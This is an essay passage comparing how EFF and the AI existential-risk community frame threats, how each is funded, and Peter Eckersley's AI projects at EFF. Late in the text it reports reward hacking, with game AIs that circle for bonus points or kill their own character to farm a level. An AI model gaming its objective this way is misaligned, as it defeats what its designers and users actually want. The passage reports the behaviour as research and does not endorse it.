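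They gave some attention to the misuse of power. Bostrom's list includes a repressive world government, perhaps one that advanced surveillance makes impossible to overthrow. But Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from about 2015, reported that weapons and social control had not been "a major focus" for either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy considered these risks potentially as important as losing control of an AI. One of its examples was governments using machine learning to analyse surveillance data, which was close to what EFF had been fighting since 2006.

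### The threat models side by side

By 2012 the two movements would have answered the basic questions of a threat model as follows.

| Question | Digital rights movement | AI existential risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm? | Governments and companies | An AI system whose makers gave it the wrong goals |
| Who suffers? | People one can name, such as AT&T's customers | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |
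| How does it happen? | Officials intercept messages, collect records or block websites | The system gathers resources for its goal and people die as a side effect |
| What counts as evidence? | Leaked documents, witnesses, official admissions, the text of a bill | Arguments about how such a system would behave, analogies, estimates of probability |
| How soon? | It has already begun | Nobody knows; perhaps within decades |
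| What is the remedy? | Court orders, damages, warrant rules, encryption | Research on safe goals before anyone builds the system, and international agreements |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Open Philanthropy cited surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that machines would match people at most professions within 10 to 40 years, which a young privacy lawyer could live to see. Digital rights groups also made claims they could not yet prove, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had to predict what a secretive agency would do.

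The two groups differed more fundamentally over remedies. Litigation works after the event. An agency breaks the law, somebody leaks the documents, and a judge orders the agency to stop. This can take many years and often fails, but society survives to try again. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Anyone who accepts this has to act before there is a victim, on evidence that no court would admit. A litigator would see that as a request to restrict people's freedom over something nobody has done.

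Responses to the September 2001 attacks had already shown how far apart these instincts were. Before the attacks, Bostrom had written in a paper that governments should spend more of their defence budgets on counter-terrorism, civil defence and monitoring epidemics. In a note added afterwards, he said that American priorities had moved in that direction and recommended going further. Elsewhere in the paper he listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, though he was not defending wiretaps. Digital rights groups spent the following decade trying to undo part of the shift in American priorities.

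### A worked example

The two ways of thinking can rank the same two problems in opposite order. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, or about 7 billion people in 2012. Suppose also that a government is certainly intercepting the messages of 100 million people in violation of their rights. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom used 1% as a low figure for all existential risks combined, and Jewel alleged that the NSA was collecting the communications of practically every American who used a phone or the internet.

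Expected-value reasoning multiplies the size of each harm by its probability. The extinction risk comes to 0.01 × 7 billion, or 70 million expected deaths, and the surveillance comes to 100 million violations. For the two to be equally bad, each violation would have to be 70% as bad as a death. If the average person has 40 years left to live, that is equivalent to losing 28 years of life. Hardly anyone would give up 28 years to keep their email private, so extinction is a much bigger problem.

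A donor also needs to know how much a gift would change. Suppose a donor can fund either AI research or a lawsuit with a one in ten chance of ending the surveillance. The lawsuit would free an expected 10 million people. The two gifts would be equally good if a person would give up the amount of life shown in the last column below to escape the surveillance. The calculation counts each life saved as 40 years.

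| Cut in extinction risk from the research | Lives counted | Expected lives saved | Break-even loss of life per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 billion | 700,000 | 2.8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 7 billion | 7 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 7 million billion | 7 million | 28 years |

The research probably wins in the first row, but the lawsuit wins in the second, since many people would give up more than a quarter of an hour to be free of surveillance. The third row counts a million future people for each person now alive, as would be the case if 7 billion people at a time lived 80-year lives for the next 80 million years. The research easily wins again there. Bostrom noted in 2002 that future generations multiply the harm of extinction, by a factor that depends on how much one discounts later benefits. *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011) later argued that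 on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

Rights-based reasoning does not add up harms in this way. A right against unreasonable searches limits what a government may do to each person, and doing good elsewhere does not entitle the government to violate it. AT&T's customers could demand an end to the interception whether it affected 100 million of them or only one. The 1% risk of extinction gives nobody a comparable claim, because no one has yet wronged anyone. On this view, the surveillance comes first because it is a present wrong that a known institution has a duty to stop.

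This doesn't forbid a donor from paying for AI research, because the right binds the government, not the donor. The two approaches conflict when a measure against extinction would itself violate rights. Suppose that monitoring 100 million people's computers would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. That would save 700,000 lives in expectation, equivalent to about three months of life for each person monitored. Someone reasoning by expected value would approve the monitoring if being monitored is less bad than losing three months of life, while a strict defender of rights would refuse either way.

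The best objection to the expected-value argument is that its answer depends on a number nobody can measure. No one in 2012 could tell whether a research grant would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Switching between those estimates reverses the ranking, and counting future people reverses it back. In 2007, Yudkowsky had described an extreme version of this problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens to use magic powers to cause immense harm. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always increase the threatened harm until the expected loss from refusing exceeds the cost of paying.

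Bostrom had a partial reply, since he thought the total risk was at least 25%, which is not a tiny probability. That estimate supports studying the subject, but it gives much less support to the claim that a particular grant or restriction would help, because any one measure may well have a tiny effect.

Rights-based reasoning has the opposite weakness, because it handles risk badly. If only certain or nearly certain violations count, a company may gamble with everyone's life as long as the odds are good, but if every risk counts, driving a car violates the rights of pedestrians. Deciding how much risk is too much requires the probabilities and numbers of people that the approach was supposed to do without. The rules on legal standing have a similar gap, because nobody could prove beforehand that extinction was certainly impending and nobody would be left to sue afterwards. The philosopher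 Robert Nozick, who treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do, wrote in 1974 that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate them to prevent a catastrophe.

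## Who paid for each movement, 2000 to 2026

In the mid-2010s the digital rights movement had much more money than the AI existential risk community. EFF alone took in $14.6 million in the year to June 2014, according to its *Statement of Activities* (2015). Around the same time, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. By 2025 a single grantmaker was committing $351 million a year to AI safety, 16 times EFF's income.

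### Members, bequests and court settlements

In 2013–14, members and other individuals gave EFF $4.8 million, and foundations gave $2.6 million. Companies gave $4.4 million, but $3.8 million of that came through Humble Bundle, an online shop that sells packages of video games and lets customers send part of the price to charity. Another $1.3 million came from cy pres awards. If some of the money from a class action settlement cannot practically reach the people the company harmed, a judge may award it to a charity that works on their behalf.

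EFF's *Annual Report 2024* gives total income of $33.2 million for the year to June 2024, helped by two windfalls. EFF's *Financial Statements* (2025) attribute 29% of revenue to one bequest, and a class action against Wells Fargo brought in $5.7 million. EFF's tax return for the next year, which leaves out unrealised investment gains, shows that income fell from $29.4 million to $21.6 million (EFF, 2026). Cy pres awards came to only $474,244, while staff costs rose by a fifth to $20.5 million, leaving a deficit of $4.2 million. EFF could afford this because it had $56.1 million in net assets.

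In an appeal to members, EFF contrasts itself with charities that concentrate on "a handful of high-dollar, powerful donors". Its more than 30,000 members paid $4.25 million in dues in 2024–25. But in the year of the windfalls, bequests were worth almost three times as much as all gifts of under $1,000. EFF does depend on a few large gifts, although people who leave it money in their wills can't pressure it by threatening to withhold future gifts.

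EFF depends less on foundations than their prominence suggests. The MacArthur Foundation's *Electronic Frontier Foundation* lists seven grants between 2003 and 2021, totaling $3.9 million. They include three-year grants of $750,000 in 2010, $600,000 in 2013 and $900,000 in 2016. Even the largest came to $300,000 a year, or about 2% of the 2018 income recorded in 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*. The Ford Foundation approved a two-year grant of $900,333 in November 2024. EFF also thanks the Open Society Foundations in its 2024 report, but doesn't give an amount. The largest foundation donor in recent tax filings is the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, a newer funder that grew out of a cryptocurrency project. Grantable's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* lists $4 million from it over 2023 and 2024.

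Smaller groups depend more on foundations. Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* lists €1.07 million from foundations and €473,542 from individuals in its preliminary figures for 2025. The Fight for the Future Education Fund, the charitable arm of an American campaign group, raised $2.3 million in the year to June 2025. In Europe, the Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2024* records nearly €900,000 of support for 25 litigation projects, an average of about €36,000 each.

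### A few very large donors

The existential risk community grew with money from a few technology investors and founders. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor in its early years, according to Campos and Schiff, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, became a major donor and helped found the Future of Life Institute. In 2015, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, which it passed on to researchers. His gift equalled about five years of MIRI's and the Future of Humanity Institute's combined budgets.

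Cryptocurrency then produced much larger sums. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Vitalik Buterin (Funder)*. That would pay for about 26 years of EFF's work at its present rate of spending, though the price of such tokens can collapse before the recipient sells them.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. By that summer, the fund had committed about $130 million across several causes, including AI. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees faced demands to return money to the exchange's creditors.

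Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the steadiest large source of AI safety funding. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. AI safety was not its main cause for most of this period. It had received about 12% of the organisation's total giving by 2024, according to one count quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026).

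Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone they came to $352 million. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving is moving quickly partly because it believes AI may transform society within a few years, and partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations ready to use their money.

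Some of those donors will probably come from AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The companies themselves have so far given modest amounts by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations.

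Other funders have also grown. Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its 2025 round came to $34.3 million, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $50 million that year to work on AI, nuclear war and similar dangers, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025).

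The foundations that support digital rights have also begun to spend more on AI. In October 2025 ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. That averages $100 million a year, which must also cover education, work and culture.

### The two sides in 2025

The most recent year with figures for both sides is 2025.

| Movement | Organisation | What the figure covers | Amount |
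|---|---|---|---:|
| Digital rights | EFF | Income, year to June 2025 | $21.6 million |
| Digital rights | Fight for the Future Education Fund | Donations and grants received, year to June 2025 | $2.3 million |
| Digital rights | Bits of Freedom | Income from individuals, foundations and companies | €1.6 million |
| Existential risk | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to AI safety | $351 million |
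| Existential risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grants for AI | $29 million |

The comparison is rough. The digital rights rows show what groups received in a year, while the others show what funders promised, sometimes for several years at once. The table also omits EPIC, EDRi and the ACLU, which is much larger than EFF but spends most of its money on work unrelated to computing. Even if including the missing digital rights work tripled the digital rights total, the two AI funders would still have committed about five times as much.

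The gap is more in the money grantmakers hold than in the money the older organisations hold. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million including matching money, just over half of its $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI was still much smaller than EFF.

### What donors were willing to pay for

The foundations that fund the two movements sort their grants into categories that hardly overlap. MacArthur's grants to EFF in 2003 and 2007 paid for work on copyright and other intellectual property. Its one grant specifically for AI, $26,000 in 2020, paid for a workshop on agencies that use AI to administer housing, disability and income support. The title of Ford's most recent grant begins *General support to protect people against ubiquitous surveillance* and goes on to mention discrimination and poor access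 to broadband. Coefficient Giving's categories are technical safety, security and field-building. A lawyer who wanted to study how governments could inspect AI laboratories without spying on the laboratories' customers would not clearly fit any of these categories.

Grant categories explain little about EFF, though. Four of its seven MacArthur grants were for general operations, and in June 2024 donors had placed no restrictions on $51.1 million of its $57.1 million in net assets. EFF could have hired someone to work on superintelligence at almost any point in the past decade without asking a funder, so its neglect of the subject was mostly its own choice. Grant categories better explain the choices of a group like Bits of Freedom, which gets about two-thirds of its income from foundations.

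The way AI funders predict results may have been a bigger obstacle. They try to estimate a grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher whose topic ten other teams are also pursuing. If those teams would have found her results anyway, funding her achieves little, however good her work is.

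Suppose a donor wants to know what work a $200,000 grant for legal research on AI would add. If EFF would otherwise have paid for the research from its reserves, the grant only adds to EFF's savings. The same grant to two young lawyers with no other funding might produce work that would not otherwise exist. Open Philanthropy first looked into AI partly because other philanthropists were giving it little attention. The same preference for neglected work counts against funding a privacy organisation with thousands of members and healthy finances.

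Nobody can measure a grant's effect on the risk of extinction, so grantmakers rely on indirect signs. Campos and Schiff point out that which signs grantmakers choose depends on their beliefs about how AI will develop. An applicant who regards superintelligence as hype will do badly by these signs, even with an excellent record in court. Fast decisions may add to this difficulty. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. An applicant with a Fields Medal can win trust that fast, but a privacy group with an unfamiliar argument would probably need longer.

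### Thiel, Palantir and other conflicts of interest

Thiel also co-founded Palantir in 2003. The company, which had early backing from the CIA's venture capital fund, makes software that lets intelligence agencies and police forces search and combine large collections of data. Thiel, the Singularity Institute's lead donor, was building this surveillance contractor while EFF was suing over the NSA's wiretaps. EFF's Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology, has since added a category for platforms like Palantir's that combine data for investigators.

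Thiel's money probably doesn't explain why the institute worried about machines and not about governments. Yudkowsky founded the institute three years before Palantir existed, and Bostrom had published his list of existential risks by 2002. The connection to Thiel could still have put off a privacy lawyer who learned of it, but to show that it did, one would need to find a digital rights group that gave Thiel as its reason for keeping away.

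Members of the existential risk community have worried more about a different conflict, that their donors were helping to build the technology they feared. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, led safety research at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic. Campos and Schiff report the complaint that the grant sped up dangerous research. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have increased the company's attention to safety. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a company that could easily replace a donor had little reason to give that donor much influence.

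Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, so they stand to gain if it prospers. But Tallinn has also funded MIRI, which wants to stop the kind of development that makes Anthropic valuable. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a combined $5 million from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of that money predates his investment in Anthropic, but one would not expect someone who gave only to protect a stake to fund MIRI.

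In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt alleges that a "well-oiled machine" is behind public fear of AI. Elsewhere, Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz and Tallinn as its funders. The grants are real and help explain why warnings of extinction reach so many legislators and film-makers, but they don't show that the warnings are false. They also cannot explain all of the fear since, as Weiss-Blatt notes, Stop AI, a protest group with some of the most extreme views, has no such backing.

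Digital rights groups have conflicts of interest too. EFF campaigned alongside Google against SOPA, and two years later companies supplied 30% of EFF's income. Most of this money came from Humble Bundle customers, however, and by 2023–24 the corporate share had fallen below 3%. Of that year's $894,100 in corporate income, $658,300 came from gifts that companies' employees or customers had chosen. In its 2025 report, EFF thanks three technology firms, Fastly, DuckDuckGo and Corellium, none of which is among the largest.

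Cy pres awards are harder to judge. The money comes from companies accused of wrongdoing, and their lawyers may have a say in who receives it, but a judge has to approve the choice and the company can't reward the recipient by renewing the gift. Bits of Freedom avoids the larger problem by refusing Big Tech money, but this leaves it with fewer companies to ask for donations. Its corporate income fell by 49% in 2025 after it lost a major donor.

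The accounts show that EFF has taken money from technology companies without depending on it, while the existential risk community depends on people who made their fortunes in technology, some of whom still own parts of AI companies. Each side can easily use these conflicts to dismiss the other as a servant of Silicon Valley, but the accounts support only a narrower criticism.

### Whether money caused the separation

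The movements differed before there was much money for work on AI risk, so funding cannot have caused the original separation. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were small because few people shared their concerns, and rich donors began giving after the arguments had persuaded them.

The donors' backgrounds also suggest that money followed existing interests. Both movements have received money from cryptocurrency, which owes a good deal to ideas that the cypherpunks and extropians once discussed with each other, but this has not brought the recipients together. Filecoin's foundation supports EFF, while Buterin and two anonymous Ethereum investors are among MIRI's largest donors.

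After 2016, funding probably kept the two movements separate. Open Philanthropy paid for training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, so someone worried about AI could build a career without meeting a privacy lawyer. With $2 million a year, the AI risk field might have had to rely on other movements for legal and lobbying skills, but with hundreds of millions it can hire its own lawyers and lobbyists.

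Few donors have paid for contact between the two communities, so there is little evidence of what such funding would do. Open Philanthropy gave EFF $199,000, about an eightieth of what it has given MIRI. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticizing social media. According to Weiss-Blatt, this was for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". The grant shows that money could draw critics of the technology industry into the campaign against extinction. But the center is not a civil liberties group, and the stated purpose was to make the existential risk community's message more consistent, not to bring in objections from digital rights groups.

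Together these two grants come to less than 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Nobody has yet offered the two movements much money to work together, so a refusal would be weak evidence that they don't want to.

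## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's work on advanced AI, 2013 to 2019

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents showed, among other things, that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could become too powerful to stop, and that giving it safe goals would be very hard.

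The two events mattered mostly to different people. Snowden's documents gave EFF evidence about programmes it had been challenging in court since 2006. Bostrom's book gave the existential risk community its fullest case so far. Musk recommended it that August, a few months before his gift to the Future of Life Institute. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, was one of the few people whose work came to involve both subjects.

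### A privacy engineer and effective altruist

Eckersley joined EFF in 2006. EFF credits him with a central role in several tools that protect people's web browsing, including Privacy Badger and Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. He also helped launch the campaign against SOPA and PIPA, according to the Internet Hall of Fame.

Eckersley also had early ties to effective altruism. *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)*, a memorial by the pseudonymous writer technicalities (2022), lists him as the eighth person to take the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income. Toby Ord, who founded the pledge, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Seth Schoen, a friend who worked with Eckersley on Let's Encrypt, said in a *FOSS Force* obituary (2022) that he also did research in economics and moral philosophy. Eckersley therefore knew people close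 to the existential risk community well before anyone paid EFF to study AI.

### What EFF and Open Philanthropy discussed

On May 27, 2015, Eckersley spoke with Nick Beckstead, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The published notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), begin with surveillance. Eckersley described XKeyscore, an NSA search tool that Snowden had revealed. An analyst types in keywords and gets a list of matching email accounts. The analyst can read foreigners' emails immediately, but probably has to click a button and enter a reason before reading an American's. Eckersley stressed that the details of that last step were speculative.

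He was more worried about what machine learning would add. The NSA seemed to believe it needed a warrant for a person to read Americans' email, but not for a computer to collect and store it. Its lawyers might therefore let software scan everyone's messages and choose whose accounts to request warrants for. EFF was seeking a court ruling against this.

The conversation then moved to armed drones. A remote shutdown code would make a drone safer, but its operator could block the signal by wrapping the antennas in aluminium foil. Requiring a human to approve every attack would probably not help in a coup, because a cooperative operator could approve every target the software proposed.

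The conversation ended with technologies that might be decades away, including brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. Today even a billionaire needs other people's cooperation, and a bad leader will struggle to get it, but an emulation with a thousand times more computing power could run a thousand copies of itself, all with the same aim. Emulations might also attack rivals out of fear, or the most aggressive might dominate through natural selection. Eckersley had similar concerns about AI, because companies did most AI research in private, which might leave power with a few people. He thought more openness could reduce that danger, but that one would have to weigh it against any disadvantages.

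Eckersley spoke with Open Philanthropy again in May 2016, this time with Jeremy Gillula, a technologist at EFF. They met the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and the analyst Helen Toner. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) is largely about the risk that thieves might copy an advanced AI program. If the program communicated freely with the internet, protecting it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Even a program with no internet connection would be hard to protect from the most capable attackers.

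According to the notes, an AI company would need about ten years to develop adequate defences against expert thieves. Gillula expected only one or two years' notice of important technical developments. If both estimates were right, a company that waited for warning signs would start at least eight years too late.

One possible defence was to run AI programs on special chips that would stop anyone from copying them elsewhere. The notes mention the film industry as a precedent, an odd one for EFF, which has long campaigned against that industry's copy controls.

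Eckersley's view of open sharing was even further from EFF's usual position. He thought developers should share AI programs openly only if they had some assurance that the programs would not compete and evolve, because an aggressive program might spread rapidly and displace the others. EFF had sued in *Bernstein* to let people publish code without permission. Eckersley did not propose a licensing law, so he did not directly contradict that position. But he accepted that some software might be too dangerous to publish, which is hard to reconcile with the usual lesson from *Bernstein*.

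Another idea in the notes, closer to EFF's legal expertise, was for lawyers and political theorists to write a kind of "constitution" that would limit the power of whoever owned an advanced AI and set out the rights and duties of everyone involved, including the AIs. The notes list EFF among the organisations with the right skills for this.

EFF had not adopted any of this as policy. According to the 2016 notes, EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" and would explore certain issues "on a contractual basis". If Eckersley wrote a paper on the subject, he might publish it through EFF or another institution, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

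In November 2016 Open Philanthropy granted EFF $199,000, roughly EFF's annual income per employee, for preliminary work on policy questions about AI progress. Its published reason was that Eckersley's background in technology policy and advocacy made him a good candidate for the work.

### Measuring the progress of AI

Eckersley launched the main project in June 2017. "What's the ratio of hype to real progress?" he asked in the announcement, *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected results from hundreds of technical papers and other people's databases. It divided AI into problems, such as vision or reading comprehension, and recorded tests for each and the scores different systems had achieved.

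EFF also labelled problems by difficulty. One label was for tasks that most capable people can do, and another was for tasks that only the best people or organisations can do. A third was for tasks beyond both, which left room to record abilities greater than any human's.

Many of the people Eckersley and Nasser thanked for advice worked on AI risk, including Ord, Toner, Katja Grace and Anders Sandberg. EFF soon contributed the data to the first AI Index, an annual survey of the field (Stanford News, 2017).

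Eckersley publicly presented the project as an alternative to speculation, saying in a 2017 article reposted by Strategic Study India (2017) that EFF wanted to know the policy implications of real AI, not "the speculative version that people get overexcited about". He had discussed brain emulations with a funder two years earlier, so he may have chosen this emphasis for a wider audience rather than lost interest in speculative questions.

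The project did not settle whether EFF wanted AI to advance quickly. The 2016 notes give one argument for speed, which is that a general AI built early will have less spare computing power to exploit than one built later, when hardware is better. They add that there were arguments on both sides and that the answer was unclear. In September 2017, an EFF post warned that broad patents might slow AI down, as IP-Watch (2018) reported. EFF was treating delay as a harm, as it would for any other software, while some people in the existential risk community would have welcomed a delay.

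### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

In February 2017 Eckersley attended a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of the workshop and was published a year later. Its 26 authors, from 14 institutions, listed themselves in order of contribution, with Eckersley fifth. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work. EFF, whose name is on the cover, released the report jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and others.

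"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers only people who deliberately use AI to harm others, with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents with highly capable AI, the main concern of many in the existential risk community. It also leaves out the broader danger that AI would concentrate power in a few companies or governments, which some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat.

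#### Surveillance

Brundage and colleagues treated surveillance as one of the main threats. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but paying people to go through it all was too expensive. AI could pick out the video clips worth watching, or analyse who talks to whom to find the likely leaders of an opposition group.

The authors did not call for new limits on what governments may collect. They recommended more research on protecting privacy and asked what technical measures and institutions could each contribute. They discussed two techniques in detail:

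- **Differential privacy** adds random noise when a developer trains a model, so that outsiders cannot use the model to work out facts about a particular person. The model usually becomes somewhat less accurate.
- **Secure multi-party computation** lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. For example, voters could work out who won an election without revealing their votes. It can make a calculation many times slower.

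The authors suggested that the second technique could allow "privacy-preserving surveillance", in which software flags suspicious people without anyone collecting the data it examines. This would protect innocent people's messages from curious officials, but it would not fully meet the objection Eckersley had described in 2015 to software that searches everyone's email for suspects.

The report also contains ideas that digital rights groups would normally resist. It notes that social media companies could limit automated propaganda by making users prove their offline identity, although EFF has long defended anonymous speech. It also discusses whether it would be feasible to monitor the hardware, data, code and talent that AI development needs, and suggests that a database of the world's computing power might later help governments enforce limits on its use. The report presents these as questions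 for research and does not endorse them, but it is an early case of EFF putting its name to a document that took such monitoring seriously.

#### Openness

AI researchers at the time usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues thought this had clear benefits but also gave tools to criminals and repressive governments. They recommended studying several alternatives:

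- researchers could assess the risks of a result before deciding how much of it to publish;
- a company could let customers use a model through its own servers without giving them a copy;
- developers could share dangerous capabilities only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards.

Software that imitates a particular person's voice was one example. Criminals could use it for fraud, so its developers might reasonably withhold some details. But security researchers might need those details to test defences.

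A digital rights lawyer would have welcomed several of the paper's cautions. It warned that companies should not use fears of misuse to justify secrecy that really protects them from competitors. It also said that keeping all the code secret would not fully work, because some developers would not comply and determined attackers could steal it. The paper compared AI to cryptography, since both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses. Governments might therefore be tempted to control AI as they had controlled encryption, which the paper said "may well be a path we should avoid".

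It is unclear which of these passages Eckersley wrote or influenced, and the authors said they still disagreed about many things. But the report shows that members of the two movements could discuss restrictions on publishing AI work without one side insisting that every restriction was censorship or the other insisting that safety always came first. They managed this partly by asking questions that a legislator writing a bill would have had to answer.

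In its short post announcing the report's release, EFF singled out one "area of particular concern", the combination of AI and insecure computers. It did not discuss the report's proposals on publication or on monitoring hardware.

### Project Maven and military AI

In April 2018 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of Google employees had objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google had said the work was for non-offensive uses only. EFF replied in a post by Eckersley that the software would apparently flag people and objects for human review, and that missile strikes might sometimes follow.

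The post listed four questions for companies to consider before they took on such work: whether there could be binding international rules for military AI, whether there was a serious process for studying the risks, whether the military would promise not to use the technology in autonomous offensive weapons, and whether an independent board would have the power to veto parts of the project and make its concerns public.

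By June, Google had decided not to renew the contract. Its executives had said the contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). EFF deserves little credit for the decision, since the employees had organised their protest before EFF commented.

That August, EFF published a longer paper for military planners and defence contractors. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, Eckersley (2018) advised them to keep machine learning away from choosing targets, firing weapons and most command decisions, at least in the near future. Some of the reasons were standard in computer security. Attackers could hack the computers that AI runs on, or put markings on a harmless object so that the AI mistook it for a threat. One team of researchers had made a model turtle whose markings caused an image classifier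 to label it a rifle.

Other reasons came from AI safety research. Eckersley explained reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In one boat-racing game, an AI steered in circles to collect bonus points and never finished the race. In another game, an AI learned to kill its own character near the end of the first level, because it could score more by repeating that level than by moving to the next.

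Eckersley thought the greatest danger would come from automated systems on opposing sides, which would react to each other in ways no one could predict and might start or widen a war that neither government wanted. He recommended talks between armed forces, international agreements, and more research into making AI predictable, which militaries should share with civilian scientists.

The paper was probably the closest EFF came in these years to the existential risk community's threat model. A privacy group would usually criticise a weapons programme because officials might abuse it, but Eckersley argued that it could also cause a disaster even if the officials meant well. Yet the paper concerned a powerful institution's near-term plans and warned that institution about "AI hype". EFF's members could agree with it without believing in superintelligence.

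### Eckersley's paper on value alignment

Later in 2018, Eckersley left EFF for the Partnership on AI, where he was director of research until 2020. Large technology companies had set up the partnership in 2016 to work on responsible AI with universities and non-profits. According to his homepage, his technical projects included SafeLife, a set of tests for whether an AI that learns by trial and error behaves safely.

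His most philosophical paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), gives his affiliation as both the Partnership on AI and EFF, but adds that neither organisation necessarily shared his views. He argued that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not try to maximise a single measure of what is good. The argument starts from a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The following four worlds, with invented numbers, illustrate it:

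1. One million people have excellent lives, worth 90 points each.
2. The same million people have 91 points each, and another 100 million people have lives barely worth living, at 1 point each.
3. All 101 million people have 2 points each.
4. All 101 million people have 3 points each.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, since the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because it is equal and has more total well-being. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone gains. It follows that world 4 is better than world 1. But many people feel sure that world 1 is at least as good as world 4, where nobody has a life much above the minimum. No consistent ranking can fit all four judgements.

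Eckersley proposed letting the AI answer that it is uncertain. He proved that it must be uncertain about at least two of the comparisons. If it were uncertain only about the comparison between worlds 1 and 4, it could still work out from the other three that world 4 is better, which would remove the uncertainty and contradict the common intuition. When the AI is uncertain, it could do nothing, ask a person, or look for an option that is clearly better. Eckersley admitted that none of these was ideal.

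The paper is relevant to the disagreement between expected-value and rights-based reasoning, which had divided the two movements from the start. Calculating expected value requires a common scale for deaths, lost privacy and everything else, and Eckersley doubted that a machine should ever be trusted with one. His examples came from both movements and included software that advises courts on which defendants are dangerous, autonomous weapons, and an open-ended AI that takes important actions without its designers' input.

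In 2021 Eckersley co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, which said that people pay too little attention to what their goals should be. "Our goal is better goals", it wrote in a statement quoted by Sophos. People in the two movements later described the institute differently. EFF said it was meant to study and call attention to the malicious use of AI. A memorial to him in technicalities noted the institute's success with people who already worried about companies maximising profit, and said that his work "bridged AI ethics and AI safety".

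Eckersley died in September 2022, aged 43, shortly after doctors diagnosed him with colon cancer.

### How much depended on one person

EFF continued to work on AI after Eckersley left, but much of what he had started did not last. EFF's page on measuring AI progress now has a note that the project was active in 2017 and that nobody has updated it since. EFF's current recommendations on AI, such as a comprehensive privacy law, do not require such measurements.

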